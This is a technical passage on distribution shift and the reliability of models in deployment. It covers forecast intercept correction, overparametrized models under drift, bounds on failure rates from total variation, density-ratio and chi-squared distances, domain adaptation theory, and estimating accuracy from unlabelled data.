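| Add the average of the last four errors | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Neither correction helps with the first forecast, because all the available errors predate the shift. If the shift lasts only one period, adding the last error raises the squared error from 0.30 to 0.35 during the shift, and from 0.05 to 0.35 in the next period, when the correction carries the old disturbance forward. A mistake in the latest data has the same effect. A forecaster can't tell from one odd observation whether it reflects a lasting shift, a temporary one or a measurement error.

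For the first forecasts after a shift, the errors have to come from another period. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of why forecasters missed the inflation of 2021, uses errors from a reference period in 1978 and 1979. The paper notes that choosing a single period is somewhat arbitrary, so it also uses an average over many starting dates.

On these figures, a model with a worse fit can also forecast better. Suppose a competing model adapts to any new mean after one period and has an R-squared of 80%, counting the accuracy it loses by adapting. Its squared error is 0.20 before the shift and again once it has adapted. The better-fitting model's squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.30 if it is left uncorrected. If a share $w$ of the period of use comes after the shift, its average squared error is $0.05 + 0.25w$, which is more than 0.20 when $w$ is above 60%. So the model with the lower R-squared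 is the better choice if a permanent shift of this size comes in the first two-fifths of the period of use. But adding the better-fitting model's last error to its next forecast gives a squared error of 0.10, which is lower than 0.20 with or without a shift.

Hendry and Mizon have a starker example, in which the outcome is just a constant plus noise. The true model forecasts the constant. A forecast that repeats the last outcome has twice the squared error, which makes its R-squared −100%, yet after a shift larger than one standard deviation of the noise it is the more accurate of the two. (They suggest that people may reasonably form their own expectations by such simple rules.)

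### British forecasts in the recession of 2008

In their 2016 overview, Castle and colleagues tested these ideas on British GDP. They fitted a range of models to data from 1958 to 2007, then forecast growth one quarter at a time from early 2008 to mid-2011, a period that includes the largest fall in output since the war. The models with the closest in-sample fit, which predicted growth either from its own past or from past growth, inflation and interest rates together, made large errors in the recession. After intercept correction or differencing, there was no significant forecast failure, though the error bands were wider.

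The vector autoregression produced some of the worst forecasts. With the same estimated coefficients in differenced form, it produced some of the best, and had the lowest error of all for quarterly growth. Corrected models also tended to do better than rules that ignored the fitted coefficients, such as assuming that growth would not change. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where the well-fitted model with a correction was the best choice after a shift. The comparison somewhat overstates every method's accuracy because it uses figures as revised by July 2011. Forecasters in 2008 had only early estimates of the latest GDP figure, and a correction would have carried forward any error in them.

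For unemployment, correction didn't help. Castle and colleagues used annual data from 1865 to 2008 and a long-standing relationship in which unemployment rises when the real interest rate exceeds the growth rate. None of their methods failed in forecasting 2009 to 2014. Uncorrected models that allowed for breaks in the historical data were the most accurate, and in 2010 the corrected versions were clearly worse. GDP had fallen by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. After GDP fell by 2% in the early 1990s, unemployment had risen from 7% to 10%.

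Castle and colleagues suggest that growth and interest rates shifted together after 2008, so that their effects on unemployment roughly cancelled. The Bank of England had cut its rate to 0.5% and bought bonds to lower long-term rates. This is plausible, but they infer the absence of a location shift in unemployment partly from the success of the forecasts. If good forecasts count as evidence that the mean did not change and bad ones as evidence that it did, the theory is hard to refute. The M1 case is more convincing because a change in the law identifies the shift independently of the forecasts. There were also only 14 forecasts of GDP and six of unemployment. In two other periods with shifts in unemployment, 1944–49 and 1975–80, adaptive methods beat uncorrected models.

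How the test period is divided can also change the ranking of the methods. Clements and Hendry describe a comparison by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen of the Norwegian central bank's model with simple differenced forecasts. In a single 12-quarter run of forecasts, the bank's model did best and a twice-differenced forecast did worst. When the researchers split the same 12 quarters into three periods and restarted the forecasts in each, the twice-differenced forecast did best. Restarting gives that forecast more chances to absorb a recent shift, whereas its extra variance builds up over long horizons.

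*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) examines averages of several forecasts of unemployment, GDP, industrial production and consumer prices. When the data included 2020 to 2022, the averages were most accurate without any correction for their past errors. When those years were excluded, a correction of the size that had worked best historically improved accuracy in every period tested. These results are roughly what one would expect from the one-period example above, because the pandemic's first economic shocks were large and partly reversed within months.

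A forecaster can also hedge between corrected and uncorrected forecasts. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) describes a method that weights the two by their recent losses, so the correction loses influence when it starts to do harm. The method requires numerical forecasts and outcomes that arrive soon enough to be useful. If the assistant gave a wrong answer about one contract, that would not produce a numerical error that could be used to correct its answer about the next.

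### Models with more coefficients than observations

Clements and Hendry mostly had in mind models with far fewer coefficients than observations. In *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, Coqueret and Laguerre (2025) study linear models with far more coefficients than observations, whose true coefficients change between training and use (*posterior drift* is another name for concept drift). Many different sets of coefficients can fit such a model's training data perfectly. They analyse the set with the smallest sum of squares, a common choice in theoretical work.

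Let $c$ be the number of coefficients per observation, $s^2$ the noise variance, and $\beta$ and $\beta^*$ the true coefficients in training and in use. Coqueret and Laguerre allow for inputs that the forecaster can't observe, but the result is simpler without them. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, then in large samples the expected squared error on a new outcome, including its noise, is

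$$s^2 + \frac{c}{1-c}\,s^2 + \lVert \beta^* - \beta \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } c < 1,$$

$$s^2 + \frac{s^2}{c-1} + \frac{1}{c}\lVert \beta^* - \beta \rVert^2 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)\lVert \beta^* \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } c > 1.$$

The double bars denote the length of a list of coefficients, so $\lVert \beta^* - \beta \rVert^2$ is the sum of their squared changes. This error from drift counts in full when the model has fewer coefficients than observations, and is divided by $c$ when it has more. The division shrinks the drift term for complex models, but the last term, the error from the signal that the model failed to learn, grows at the same time.

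To see how these effects combine, take the noise variance of 0.05 and the signal of 0.95 from the earlier example. Suppose the new coefficients are as strong overall as the old ones but have a correlation of only 0.5 with them. The sum of squared changes is then 0.95.

| Coefficients per observation | In-sample R-squared | Squared error without drift | Squared error with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
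| 0.5 | 97.5% | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Always forecasting zero, the mean outcome, would give an error of 1.00. Drift adds only 0.02 to the largest model's error, but its forecasts were almost worthless before the drift, despite a perfect in-sample fit. The smallest model's error rises far more because it had learned far more about the old coefficients.

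Coqueret and Laguerre focus mainly on investment, where the results differ. They consider a strategy that holds shares in proportion to their forecast return. Its average profit is proportional to the overlap between the old and new coefficients, a result they confirmed in simulations with 100 observations and up to 300 inputs. If the old and new coefficients have a correlation of 0.5 and equal strength, drift halves the average profit whatever the size of the model. They also calculate the Sharpe ratio, which is average profit divided by the standard deviation of profit. Drift reduces this ratio more for models with more coefficients than observations, and more when the signal is weak, as it usually is in financial data. Whether complexity protects against drift therefore depends on the measure of loss.

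Coqueret and Laguerre then forecast American share returns with a procedure that Kelly, Malamud and Zhou had proposed in 2024. The procedure turns 15 financial and economic series into many random nonlinear functions. Coqueret and Laguerre used 600 of these, fitted their coefficients to the previous 12 months, and forecast the next month, so $c$ was 50. With the original settings, the strategy's average return was 7.24% a month in 2005–2019 but only 0.52% in 1975–1989. An investor who chose the best-performing setting in 1974 would have hoped for about 5% a month and earned less than 1%. These returns are so large partly because the positions are extremely risky, with an estimated annual volatility above 100%.

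A simpler model, which used the 15 series directly, did not solve the problem. With only a light penalty on large coefficients, it lost an average of 5.87% a month from 1930 to 2019. Part of the reason may be that 15 coefficients and 12 observations make $c$ equal to 1.25, where the second term of the formula is four times the noise variance. With a heavy penalty, the simpler model earned 6.40% a month. The complex model earned 5.75% with the same penalty and with its settings chosen from the previous 15 years' results.

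It is harder to tell how much of the instability comes from drift. The model re-estimates its coefficients every month, so the relevant drift is the change in the true coefficients over about a year. A difference between 1975–1989 and 2005–2019 could also mean that returns were less predictable in the earlier period. To isolate drift, Coqueret and Laguerre generated artificial returns from the inputs and the estimated coefficients, so that the relationship the model had learned continued to hold. The strategy then did substantially better. But they added no noise to these returns, so the comparison removes noise as well as drift and probably overstates the damage from drift.

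## Bounds that add the distance between training and deployment

No test on the training data can reveal a later shift, so bounding the failure rate in deployment also requires a limit on how far the deployment distribution has moved from the training distribution. Learning theorists have derived many bounds of this kind. They start with the failure rate before the shift and add a term for the size of the shift, and they differ mainly in how they measure that size.

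### Three prices for a shift

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the deployment distribution, both over pairs of an input and its correct output. A fixed model fails on some set of these pairs. Let $p$ be the probability of that set under $P$, and $q$ its probability under $Q$.

The *additive* bound is the cap from the opening section. The total variation distance $\delta$ covers every event, including "the model fails", so

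$$q \le p + \delta.$$

A *multiplicative* bound uses the density ratio $w$, here for pairs instead of inputs alone. Let $F$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If $w$ is never larger than $B$, then

$$q = \mathbb{E}_P[wF] \le Bp.$$

A *chi-squared* bound depends on the ratio's average behaviour instead of its largest value. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]$, is the average squared difference between the ratio and 1. Since $w$ averages 1 under $P$, the change in the failure rate is a covariance:

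$$q - p = \mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(F-p)].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

$$q \le p + \sqrt{\chi^2\, p(1-p)}.$$

Before any shift, the 95% upper bound on the assistant's failure rate was 0.29%. The table shows each bound applied to that rate and, for comparison, to a rate of one in a million.

| Bound | Assumed shift | New limit, from 0.29% | New limit, from one in a million |
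|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | total variation distance of 0.05 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Multiplicative | largest density ratio of 5 | 1.5% | 0.0005% |
| Chi-squared | chi-squared divergence of 1 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Only the multiplicative bound ensures that rare failures stay rare. A total variation distance of 0.05 allows 5% of all cases to become failures, however few there were before. The term that the chi-squared bound adds shrinks as failures become rarer, but only with the square root of $p$, so the limit is about 20 times the old rate in one column and 1,000 times in the other. A cap on the density ratio applies to every failing case separately, so the failure rate can't grow by more than that factor. Given only $p$ and the size of the shift, none of these bounds can be tightened, because for each of them some shift reaches the limit. For the additive bound, that shift moves 5% of the probability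 from successes to failures.

The multiplicative bound also assumes the most. If deployment includes a kind of case that never occurs in training, the density ratio is infinite for that kind, and both the multiplicative and the chi-squared bounds are vacuous. Concept drift can have the same effect. Suppose that each question has one correct answer, and that the correct answers to 2% of questions change while the questions stay the same. The new pairs of question and answer never occurred before, so their ratio is infinite, while the total variation distance is just 0.02 and the additive bound is 2.3%. (If outcomes are partly random, the ratio can stay finite. When a group's chance of defaulting on a loan rises from 2% to 6%, the ratio for its defaults is 3.)

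The additive and multiplicative bounds work well together when only a few cases are new. If 1% of deployment cases are of entirely new kinds, and the density ratio for the rest is at most 5, the failure rate is at most 1% + 0.99 × 1.45%, or about 2.4%.

In the earlier example, long documents rose from 10% of the assistant's cases to 40%. The total variation distance was 0.3, the largest density ratio was 4, and the chi-squared divergence was 1. With a measured failure rate of 0.2%, the additive limit is 30.2%, the chi-squared limit is 4.7%, and the multiplicative limit is 0.8%. The actual new rate was 0.5%.

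Someone who knows the density ratio for every kind of input, and knows that nothing else has changed, can do better than any of these bounds by weighting the test failures that gave the 0.5%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 0.13 percentage points, roughly what the developers would get from 2,800 cases drawn from deployment. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes guarantees for models trained on weighted data in which this loss of precision depends on the Rényi divergence, a family of distances that includes $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$. The three bounds are for people who know only a limit on the size of the shift.

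### A distance that ignores most differences

Even a limit on the total variation distance is hard to get from data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) points out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. With long documents, for example, almost every document in a sample is unique, so two samples will have no document in common whether they come from the same distribution or from completely different ones.

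They also argue that this distance is stricter than necessary, because it allows for a change in any event at all. Their alternative considers only events that the models in a given class can produce. Take any two models from the class and find the share of inputs on which they disagree, once in training and once in deployment. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between these two shares for any pair of models. (It is half of what they call the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence, and never larger than the total variation distance between the inputs.) Their bound states that for every model $h$ in the class,

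$$q(h) \le p(h) + \Delta + \lambda.$$

Here $p(h)$ and $q(h)$ are the model's failure rates in training and deployment, and $\lambda$ is the *joint error*, the lowest sum of the two failure rates that any single model in the class achieves.

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the model that achieves this lowest sum. In deployment, $h$ can fail only where $h^*$ fails or where the two models disagree. They disagree in deployment at most $\Delta$ more often than in training, and in training they disagree only where at least one of them fails. Adding these up gives

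$$q(h) \le q(h^*) + \Delta + p(h) + p(h^*),$$

and $p(h^*) + q(h^*)$ is $\lambda$.

Developers can estimate $\Delta$ without knowing any correct outputs. For a closely related distance, Ben-David and colleagues show that the task amounts to training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The better it can separate them, the larger the distance. Finding the best such classifier is usually intractable, so in practice they use an approximation. The estimate also has a sampling error that depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. With VC dimension $d$ and $m$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, their 95% guarantee adds

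$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m) + \ln 40}{m}}.$$

For $d = 10$, this is 57 percentage points with 10,000 inputs from each distribution, and still about 7 points with a million. Neither figure is much use for bounding the failure rate of an assistant that fails on 0.2% of its cases, and neural networks have VC dimensions far larger than 10.

A bigger difficulty is that $\lambda$ includes the failure rate of $h^*$ in deployment, which depends on correct outputs that the training data don't contain. Suppose the inputs stay the same but a change in the law reverses the correct yes-or-no answer for 3% of the assistant's questions. On each of those questions, a fixed model is wrong either before the change or after it, so $\lambda$ is at least 3%. If the law hadn't changed, $\lambda$ could be close to zero. The training data and the deployment inputs are identical in both cases, so no calculation that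 uses only them can distinguish the two values.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise notes that measuring this term usually takes some labelled data from deployment, and that reducing the distance between the inputs to zero may not be enough for good performance. Some versions of the bound omit $\lambda$. *On $f$-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) explains that the term arises from comparing everything with $h^*$, and that comparing with the rules that give the correct outputs avoids it. But these versions replace $\lambda$ with how often the rule from one distribution gives wrong answers on the other, and measuring that also requires knowing the correct answers in deployment.

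People often assume that $\lambda$ is small. Ben-David and colleagues reasonably argue this for spam filters, since users generally agree on what counts as spam. The assumption is much harder to defend for fraud or credit, where the correct output is likely to change.

### Gradual drift and the best amount of history

A little labelled data from deployment reduces the dependence on $\lambda$. Ben-David and colleagues consider training on a mixture that gives weight $\alpha$ to deployment cases and $1-\alpha$ to the original training cases. The model's failure rate on this mixture differs from its failure rate in deployment by at most $(1-\alpha)(\Delta + \lambda)$. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the error from the shift but increases the sampling error, because there are few deployment cases.

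The same trade-off determines how much history to use when a distribution drifts steadily. Suppose that cases arrive one at a time, that the distribution moves by at most $D$ in total variation distance from each case to the next, and that the models have VC dimension $d$. A developer trains on the latest $n$ cases. Ignoring constants, the sampling error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The oldest case comes from a distribution at most about $nD$ away from the current one, so drift adds an error of up to $nD$. The sum is close to its minimum when the two are equal:

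$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = nD, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \left(\frac{d}{D^2}\right)^{1/3} \quad\text{and}\quad nD = (dD)^{1/3}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $D = 0.00001$, the best window is about 4,600 cases and the error is about 0.05. This is the excess over the error of the best model in the class, which may itself fail often. A longer record doesn't help, since anything before the last few thousand cases is too old. Halving the error requires drift eight times slower. To get within 0.1 percentage points of the best model, which is about the precision the assistant needs, $D$ would have to be one in ten billion and the window would be 10 million cases.

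Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, credit this rate to a 1998 paper by Long and note that in general no method can improve on it except in the constants. But choosing the window this way requires knowing $D$, which they call unrealistic. Their method doesn't need $D$. It starts with only the latest case and repeatedly tries to double the window. At each step, it compares the average loss of every model on the current window with its average loss on one twice as long, and finds the largest difference. If sampling noise could explain that difference, it accepts the longer window. Otherwise some drift must have occurred, and it stops. The resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee.

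This is an improvement, but it still assumes independent cases, and the comparison at each step can be hard to compute. The guarantee also covers only the distribution at the time of training, so it accounts for past drift but not for changes after developers freeze the model. With $D = 0.00001$, the additive bound for the assistant rises from 0.29% to 5.3% over its first 5,000 cases in use, and it is vacuous after 100,000.

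If the changes are abrupt, the best window depends on when the last one occurred. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026), by Tobias Brock and Thomas Nagler, analyses this case. A longer window again reduces sampling error, but any data from before the last change bias the model towards a relationship that no longer holds.

Some problems allow lower errors than $(dD)^{1/3}$. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results showing that if some model in the class is always right, the achievable error is about $(dD)^{1/2}$, which is 0.01 in the example. It also proves that the same rate applies when each label is wrong with a probability that can vary by input but stays below a fixed limit under one half. However, the method that achieves this rate has to search the whole class and can take exponential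 time.

Ma and colleagues then give a fast algorithm for *halfspaces*, classifiers that answer yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. Its excess error grows with $D^{1/3}$ instead of $D^{1/2}$. For drift of one in a million per case, and ignoring all other factors, that is 1% instead of 0.1%. They also give evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better. In their construction, the true label is the same for every input until near the end of the record, then changes for a slowly growing share of inputs in an unknown direction. Label noise makes this change very hard to detect, and they prove that a broad family of methods based on low-degree polynomials cannot detect it. Extending this result to all fast algorithms relies on a conjecture. If the conjecture is right, developers who know the exact rate of drift and have unlimited data may still be unable to reach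 the error that is statistically achievable.

### Choosing between models on an old record

Drift also affects the choice of which model to release. Developers often choose by *cross-validation*, in which they repeatedly train each candidate on one part of the record and test it on another, then pick the candidate with the lowest average error. For data that arrive over time, they train on a few consecutive periods in each round, or *fold*, and test on the next period. If every fold has equal weight, results from decades ago count as much as last year's.

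*Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026), a single-author preprint, bounds how much worse the chosen candidate can be than the best one. The bound's drift term is a weighted average of the total variation distances between the periods involved. With equal weights, this term rises to its maximum as the record gets longer, because nearly all the folds are then old. Putting more weight on recent folds lowers the drift term but raises the noise term. If only the latest of $K$ folds counts, the noise term is $\sqrt{K}$ times as large as with equal weights.

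Baranovski compared three ways of weighting folds on two American datasets: equal weights, the latest fold only, and a half-life rule that halves a fold's weight every five periods. The first dataset covers workers' earnings from 1975 to 2025, and each candidate predicted hourly wages from a single characteristic. Sex was the best predictor until 1982, and education was from 1983 onwards. With 2,000 workers a year, using only the latest fold picked up the change almost immediately, while the half-life rule took until 1988 and equal weights until 1990. With 100 or fewer workers a year, a single year was too noisy, and using only the latest fold did three to four times worse than the half-life rule.

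Flight delays from 2010 to 2025 gave the opposite result. The hour of departure was the best predictor in 137 of the 186 months tested. In the other months another predictor was slightly better, usually for only a month or two. With 250 or more flights a month, equal weights did best, and relying on the latest fold did worst because it kept switching to predictors whose lead was about to end. The half-life rule was never the worst of the three on either dataset, although with 250 flights a month its excess error was 2.4 times that of the best weighting.

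These results are useful advice on model selection, but the effects were modest. On the earnings data with 2,000 workers a year, the worst average loss from equal weights was 0.012, compared with a total squared error of about 0.28. The results also don't test the bound, which Baranovski could not calculate because nobody knows the constants that describe how fast the distributions drift. The bound's noise terms alone were about 200 times the excess error observed. Baranovski used the bound only to predict which way the weights should change as the samples grow.

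Part of the looseness comes from measuring drift by how much the models' risks change. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, argue that such measures can be far too large because they respond to changes that don't affect the best model. Brock and Nagler instead measure how far the best model moves. In the earlier forecasting example, suppose the noise variance rises from 0.05 to 0.20 and the true coefficients stay the same. Every model's expected squared error rises by 0.15, but the best model doesn't change, so by their measure there is no drift.

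That conclusion is right for a developer who is retraining a model, since the old data are as useful as ever for finding the coefficients, but wrong for someone who relies on the model's error rate. If a forecast counts as a failure when it misses by more than about 0.45, the failure rate has risen from 4.6% to about 32%. Much of the theory of learning under drift bounds only how far a model falls short of the best available one, which does not bound how often the model fails.

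### Drift in directions that affect the model

Another weakness of total variation distance is that it can be large even when the change in inputs doesn't affect the model's output, as with the pathology images in the opening section. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026), also a single-author preprint, replaces the distance with a measure of how quickly drift changes the model's score. Let $X_t$ be an input at time $t$, and $\dot{X}_t$ its speed and direction of change. The *Jacobian* $J_f$ describes how strongly the score responds to a small change in each part of the input. The product $J_f(X_t)\dot{X}_t$ is the rate at which the score changes. If the score doesn't depend on the part of the input that is drifting, the product is zero, however fast the drift.

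Over a deployment of length $T$, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \le \frac{\beta^2 T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_f(X_t)\dot{X}_t\rVert^2\,dt,$$

where $r$ is the risk at a random moment of the deployment and $\beta$ limits how much the risk can change for a given change in the score. The bound can be fairly tight. If the score moves steadily and the risk rises in proportion by a total of $s$, the standard deviation of the risk is about $0.29s$, and the bound allows $0.32s$.

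The bound limits how much the risk varies over time, not how high it is. If a model consistently fails on half its cases, the variance of its risk is zero. The proof also requires the risk to change smoothly with the inputs, but the failure score for a single case jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary.

The bound also requires that any change in the risk come from a change in the model's score. This condition can fail even under pure covariate shift. If the inputs move to a region where the correct output is less predictable, the risk can change while the score stays the same. In Landers's simulations, the bound failed in all 400 runs in which the predictability varied. It held once Landers added a term for this effect, but calculating that term requires knowing how the correct outputs depend on the inputs. The theory excludes concept drift.

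The main practical test used 16 gas sensors that aged over three years. Landers trained networks to recognise five gases from early measurements, froze them, and tested them on later ones. Landers penalised some networks for sensitivity to input changes, either in every direction or mainly in four directions (out of 128) in which the earlier measurements had been drifting.

| Penalty on sensitivity | Average accuracy | Variance of the loss over time |
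|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.646 |
| Only along the drift | 68.0% | 0.340 |
| Strong along the drift, weak elsewhere | 66.0% | 0.179 |
| Equal in all directions | 50.3% | 0.021 |

The direction of the drift matters. Four directions estimated from the earlier drift worked better than each of ten random sets of four, which on average gave about the same accuracy as no penalty. But the most stable network was also the least accurate, so low variance over time does not reliably indicate a low failure rate.

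### When nobody knows the size of the shift

The main objection to all these bounds is that they take the size of the future shift as given. If a developer assumes a total variation distance of 0.05 or a density ratio of 5, that assumption largely determines the bound. Data can show how fast a distribution drifted in the past, but past drift doesn't limit future drift. In the British money-demand example, a bound based on past drift would have failed along with the forecasts.

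*Distributionally robust* methods calculate the worst risk over every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution, without predicting the shift. Some train a model to keep that worst risk low. Developers of an existing model can also choose the highest acceptable failure rate, $\tau$, and report the largest shift for which the failure rate is guaranteed to stay at or below it. Solving the three bounds for that shift gives a total variation distance of $\tau - p$, a density ratio of $\tau/p$ and a chi-squared divergence of $(\tau - p)^2 / (p(1-p))$. The table gives these limits for the assistant, with $p$ at 0.29%.

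| Highest acceptable failure rate | Total variation distance | Largest density ratio | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.002 | 1.7 | 0.0015 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 3.4 | 0.017 |
| 5% | 0.047 | 17 | 0.77 |

A statement such as "the failure rate stays below 1% unless some kind of case becomes more than 3.4 times as common" doesn't require a forecast. The assistant's users can compare it with their own plans, which they may know much better than its developers do. The statement makes the assumption visible, but the objection remains, since somebody still has to judge whether a shift of that size is likely.

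The limits are also very conservative, because they allow for the worst shift of each size. The earlier shift to 40% long documents exceeds all three limits for a 1% failure rate, but the rate reached only 0.5%.

Restricting the kinds of shift gives tighter bounds. Suppose the developers assume that only the mix of short and long documents will change. The assistant failed on 11 of 1,000 long documents, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.8% for long documents, and the bound for short documents is much lower. The overall failure rate is therefore at most about 1.8% for any mix. If every document is long, the multiplicative bound, with a density ratio of 10, is 2.9%, and the additive bound is over 90%. The developers no longer have to guess the size of the shift, but they have to be right that next year's long documents will be no harder than the ones they tested.

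## Estimating the failure rate from unlabelled deployment data

After release, developers have many inputs from deployment but few known correct answers to check the model's outputs against. The assistant may read a million documents in a month. A simple script can count the long ones, but someone has to grade the assistant's answers to find out how many were wrong. Several methods try to avoid this grading by estimating the failure rate from the inputs and the model's own outputs.

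### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a bank trains a model to detect fraud. In the training data, 10% of payments are fraudulent. A warning sign, such as a new delivery address, appears in 90% of the fraudulent payments and 10% of the honest ones. The model labels every payment with the sign as fraud, so it is wrong on 10% of the training payments. In deployment, the share of payments with the sign rises from 18% to 50%.

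This could be covariate shift, in which payments with and without the sign are each as likely to be fraudulent as before. Half of the payments with the sign are then fraudulent, as are about 1.2% of the others, and the model is now wrong on 25.6% of payments. Or it could be *label shift*, in which the correct outputs change in frequency but the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. In that case, fraud has risen to 50% of payments, but the model still errs on 10% of fraudulent payments and 10% of honest ones, so its failure rate is still 10%. The bank's data are identical in both cases, so the bank can't tell from them which failure rate is the true one.

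*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example and proves a general result. A method that has to work for any classifier can determine accuracy in deployment only if its assumptions, together with the distributions of the training data and the deployment inputs, leave just one possible relation between inputs and correct outputs. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model for the new data. Collecting more inputs doesn't help, because the result holds even when both distributions are known perfectly. With no assumptions, the fraud model's failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

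If the bank knows whether it faces covariate shift or label shift, and deployment brings no entirely new kinds of case, it can estimate the failure rate from unlabelled data. The methods below are for people who don't know this, and their assumptions are harder to check.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier usually gives each possible label a probability. The simplest estimate of its accuracy is its *average confidence*, the average probability it gives to the label it chooses. This works if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. But networks calibrated on their training distribution are rarely calibrated on new kinds of data.

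Garg and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) instead. Developers score the model's confidence on held-out cases from the training distribution, then set a threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the measured failure rate. The share of deployment cases below that threshold is the estimated failure rate. If the assistant gave a confidence score with each answer, the threshold would be just above the 20 lowest scores in its 10,000 test cases. If 50 of the next 10,000 answers scored below it, ATC would estimate a failure rate of 0.5%.

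The 20 least confident answers don't have to be the 20 wrong ones. If some wrong answers score above the threshold, an equal number of correct answers score below it, and the two errors cancel. ATC assumes they will still cancel after the shift.

Garg and colleagues show how ATC can fail for a simple classifier with two features. One feature is reliable, and the other is *spurious*, meaning it merely tends to accompany the correct label in the training data. If that tendency weakens, accuracy falls and ATC measures the fall correctly. But if the reliable feature also takes a narrower range of values, the correct answers with low confidence can disappear while the confident errors remain, which makes ATC overestimate accuracy.

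The table gives the average error of both estimates, in percentage points of accuracy, in some of the tests after a standard recalibration on the training distribution.

| Task and shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images, natural shifts | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews, natural shifts | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, natural shifts | 11.0 | 7.1 |
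| Non-living objects, same subcategories as in training | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Non-living objects, new subcategories | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was usually much better, but its errors were large when the deployment data contained new kinds of object under familiar labels. The model used for the reviews and comments was DistilBERT, a small text classifier very different from a current AI assistant. An average error of one or two percentage points is good only for a model that fails fairly often, and would be too large to tell whether the assistant's failure rate had risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

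### A line from old accuracy to new accuracy

ATC looks at one model at a time. Comparing many models reveals a pattern that the distance-based bounds of Ben-David and colleagues would not lead anyone to expect. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and measured the accuracy of each on its training distribution and on a shifted one. For many shifts, the results fell almost exactly on a line:

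$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b.$$

The *probit* function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a newly collected version, the line had an R-squared of 0.997. For satellite images from later years, the R-squared was 0.984. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks, and changing the amount of training data only moved models along it.

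*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line to probit-transformed accuracies for another remake of the same photographs, with a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. A model with 95% accuracy on the old photographs should have about 88% on the new ones, and a model with 90% should have about 81%. In-sample fit can therefore predict new accuracy even when the two are quite different. This assumes that the model lies on the same line as the models used to fit that line.

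Miller and colleagues prove that a line must appear in one simple case. Suppose two equally common classes have inputs centred on $m$ and $-m$, with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $k$ dimensions. A linear classifier answers according to the sign of $\theta \cdot x$, where $\theta$ has length 1. It is right with probability $\Phi(\theta \cdot m/\sigma)$, so its probit accuracy is $\theta \cdot m/\sigma$. Now let the shift multiply the mean by $r$ and the noise by $g$, and also push the mean a distance $h$ in a random direction $u$. The new probit accuracy is

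$$\frac{\theta \cdot (rm + hu)}{g\sigma} = \frac{r}{g}\cdot\frac{\theta \cdot m}{\sigma} + \frac{h\,(\theta \cdot u)}{g\sigma}.$$

The first term is a line with slope $r/g$. The second is close to zero when the number of dimensions $k$ is large, because a random direction $u$ is then almost perpendicular to $\theta$, and $\theta \cdot u$ is only about $1/\sqrt{k}$ in size.

The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier, and the noise to keep its shape. The condition on the noise seems to matter in practice. When Miller and colleagues added noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, R-squared was 0.44 if the noise was equally strong in every direction and 0.93 if it had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs. But the theory is incomplete, since its line passes through the origin and the line for the remade photographs doesn't.

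*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2024) proves related results for linear models with a penalty on large coefficients. The results assume covariate shift, normally distributed inputs, and very large numbers of inputs and observations. Under these assumptions, as the penalty or the amount of data varies, the failure rate on new data increases with the failure rate on old data along a single curve. This holds for squared error only if the shift doesn't favour the inputs that matter most, or least, for the outcome. It can fail for the logistic loss, which developers often use to train classifiers, so the model with the lowest logistic loss on old data may not have the lowest on new data.

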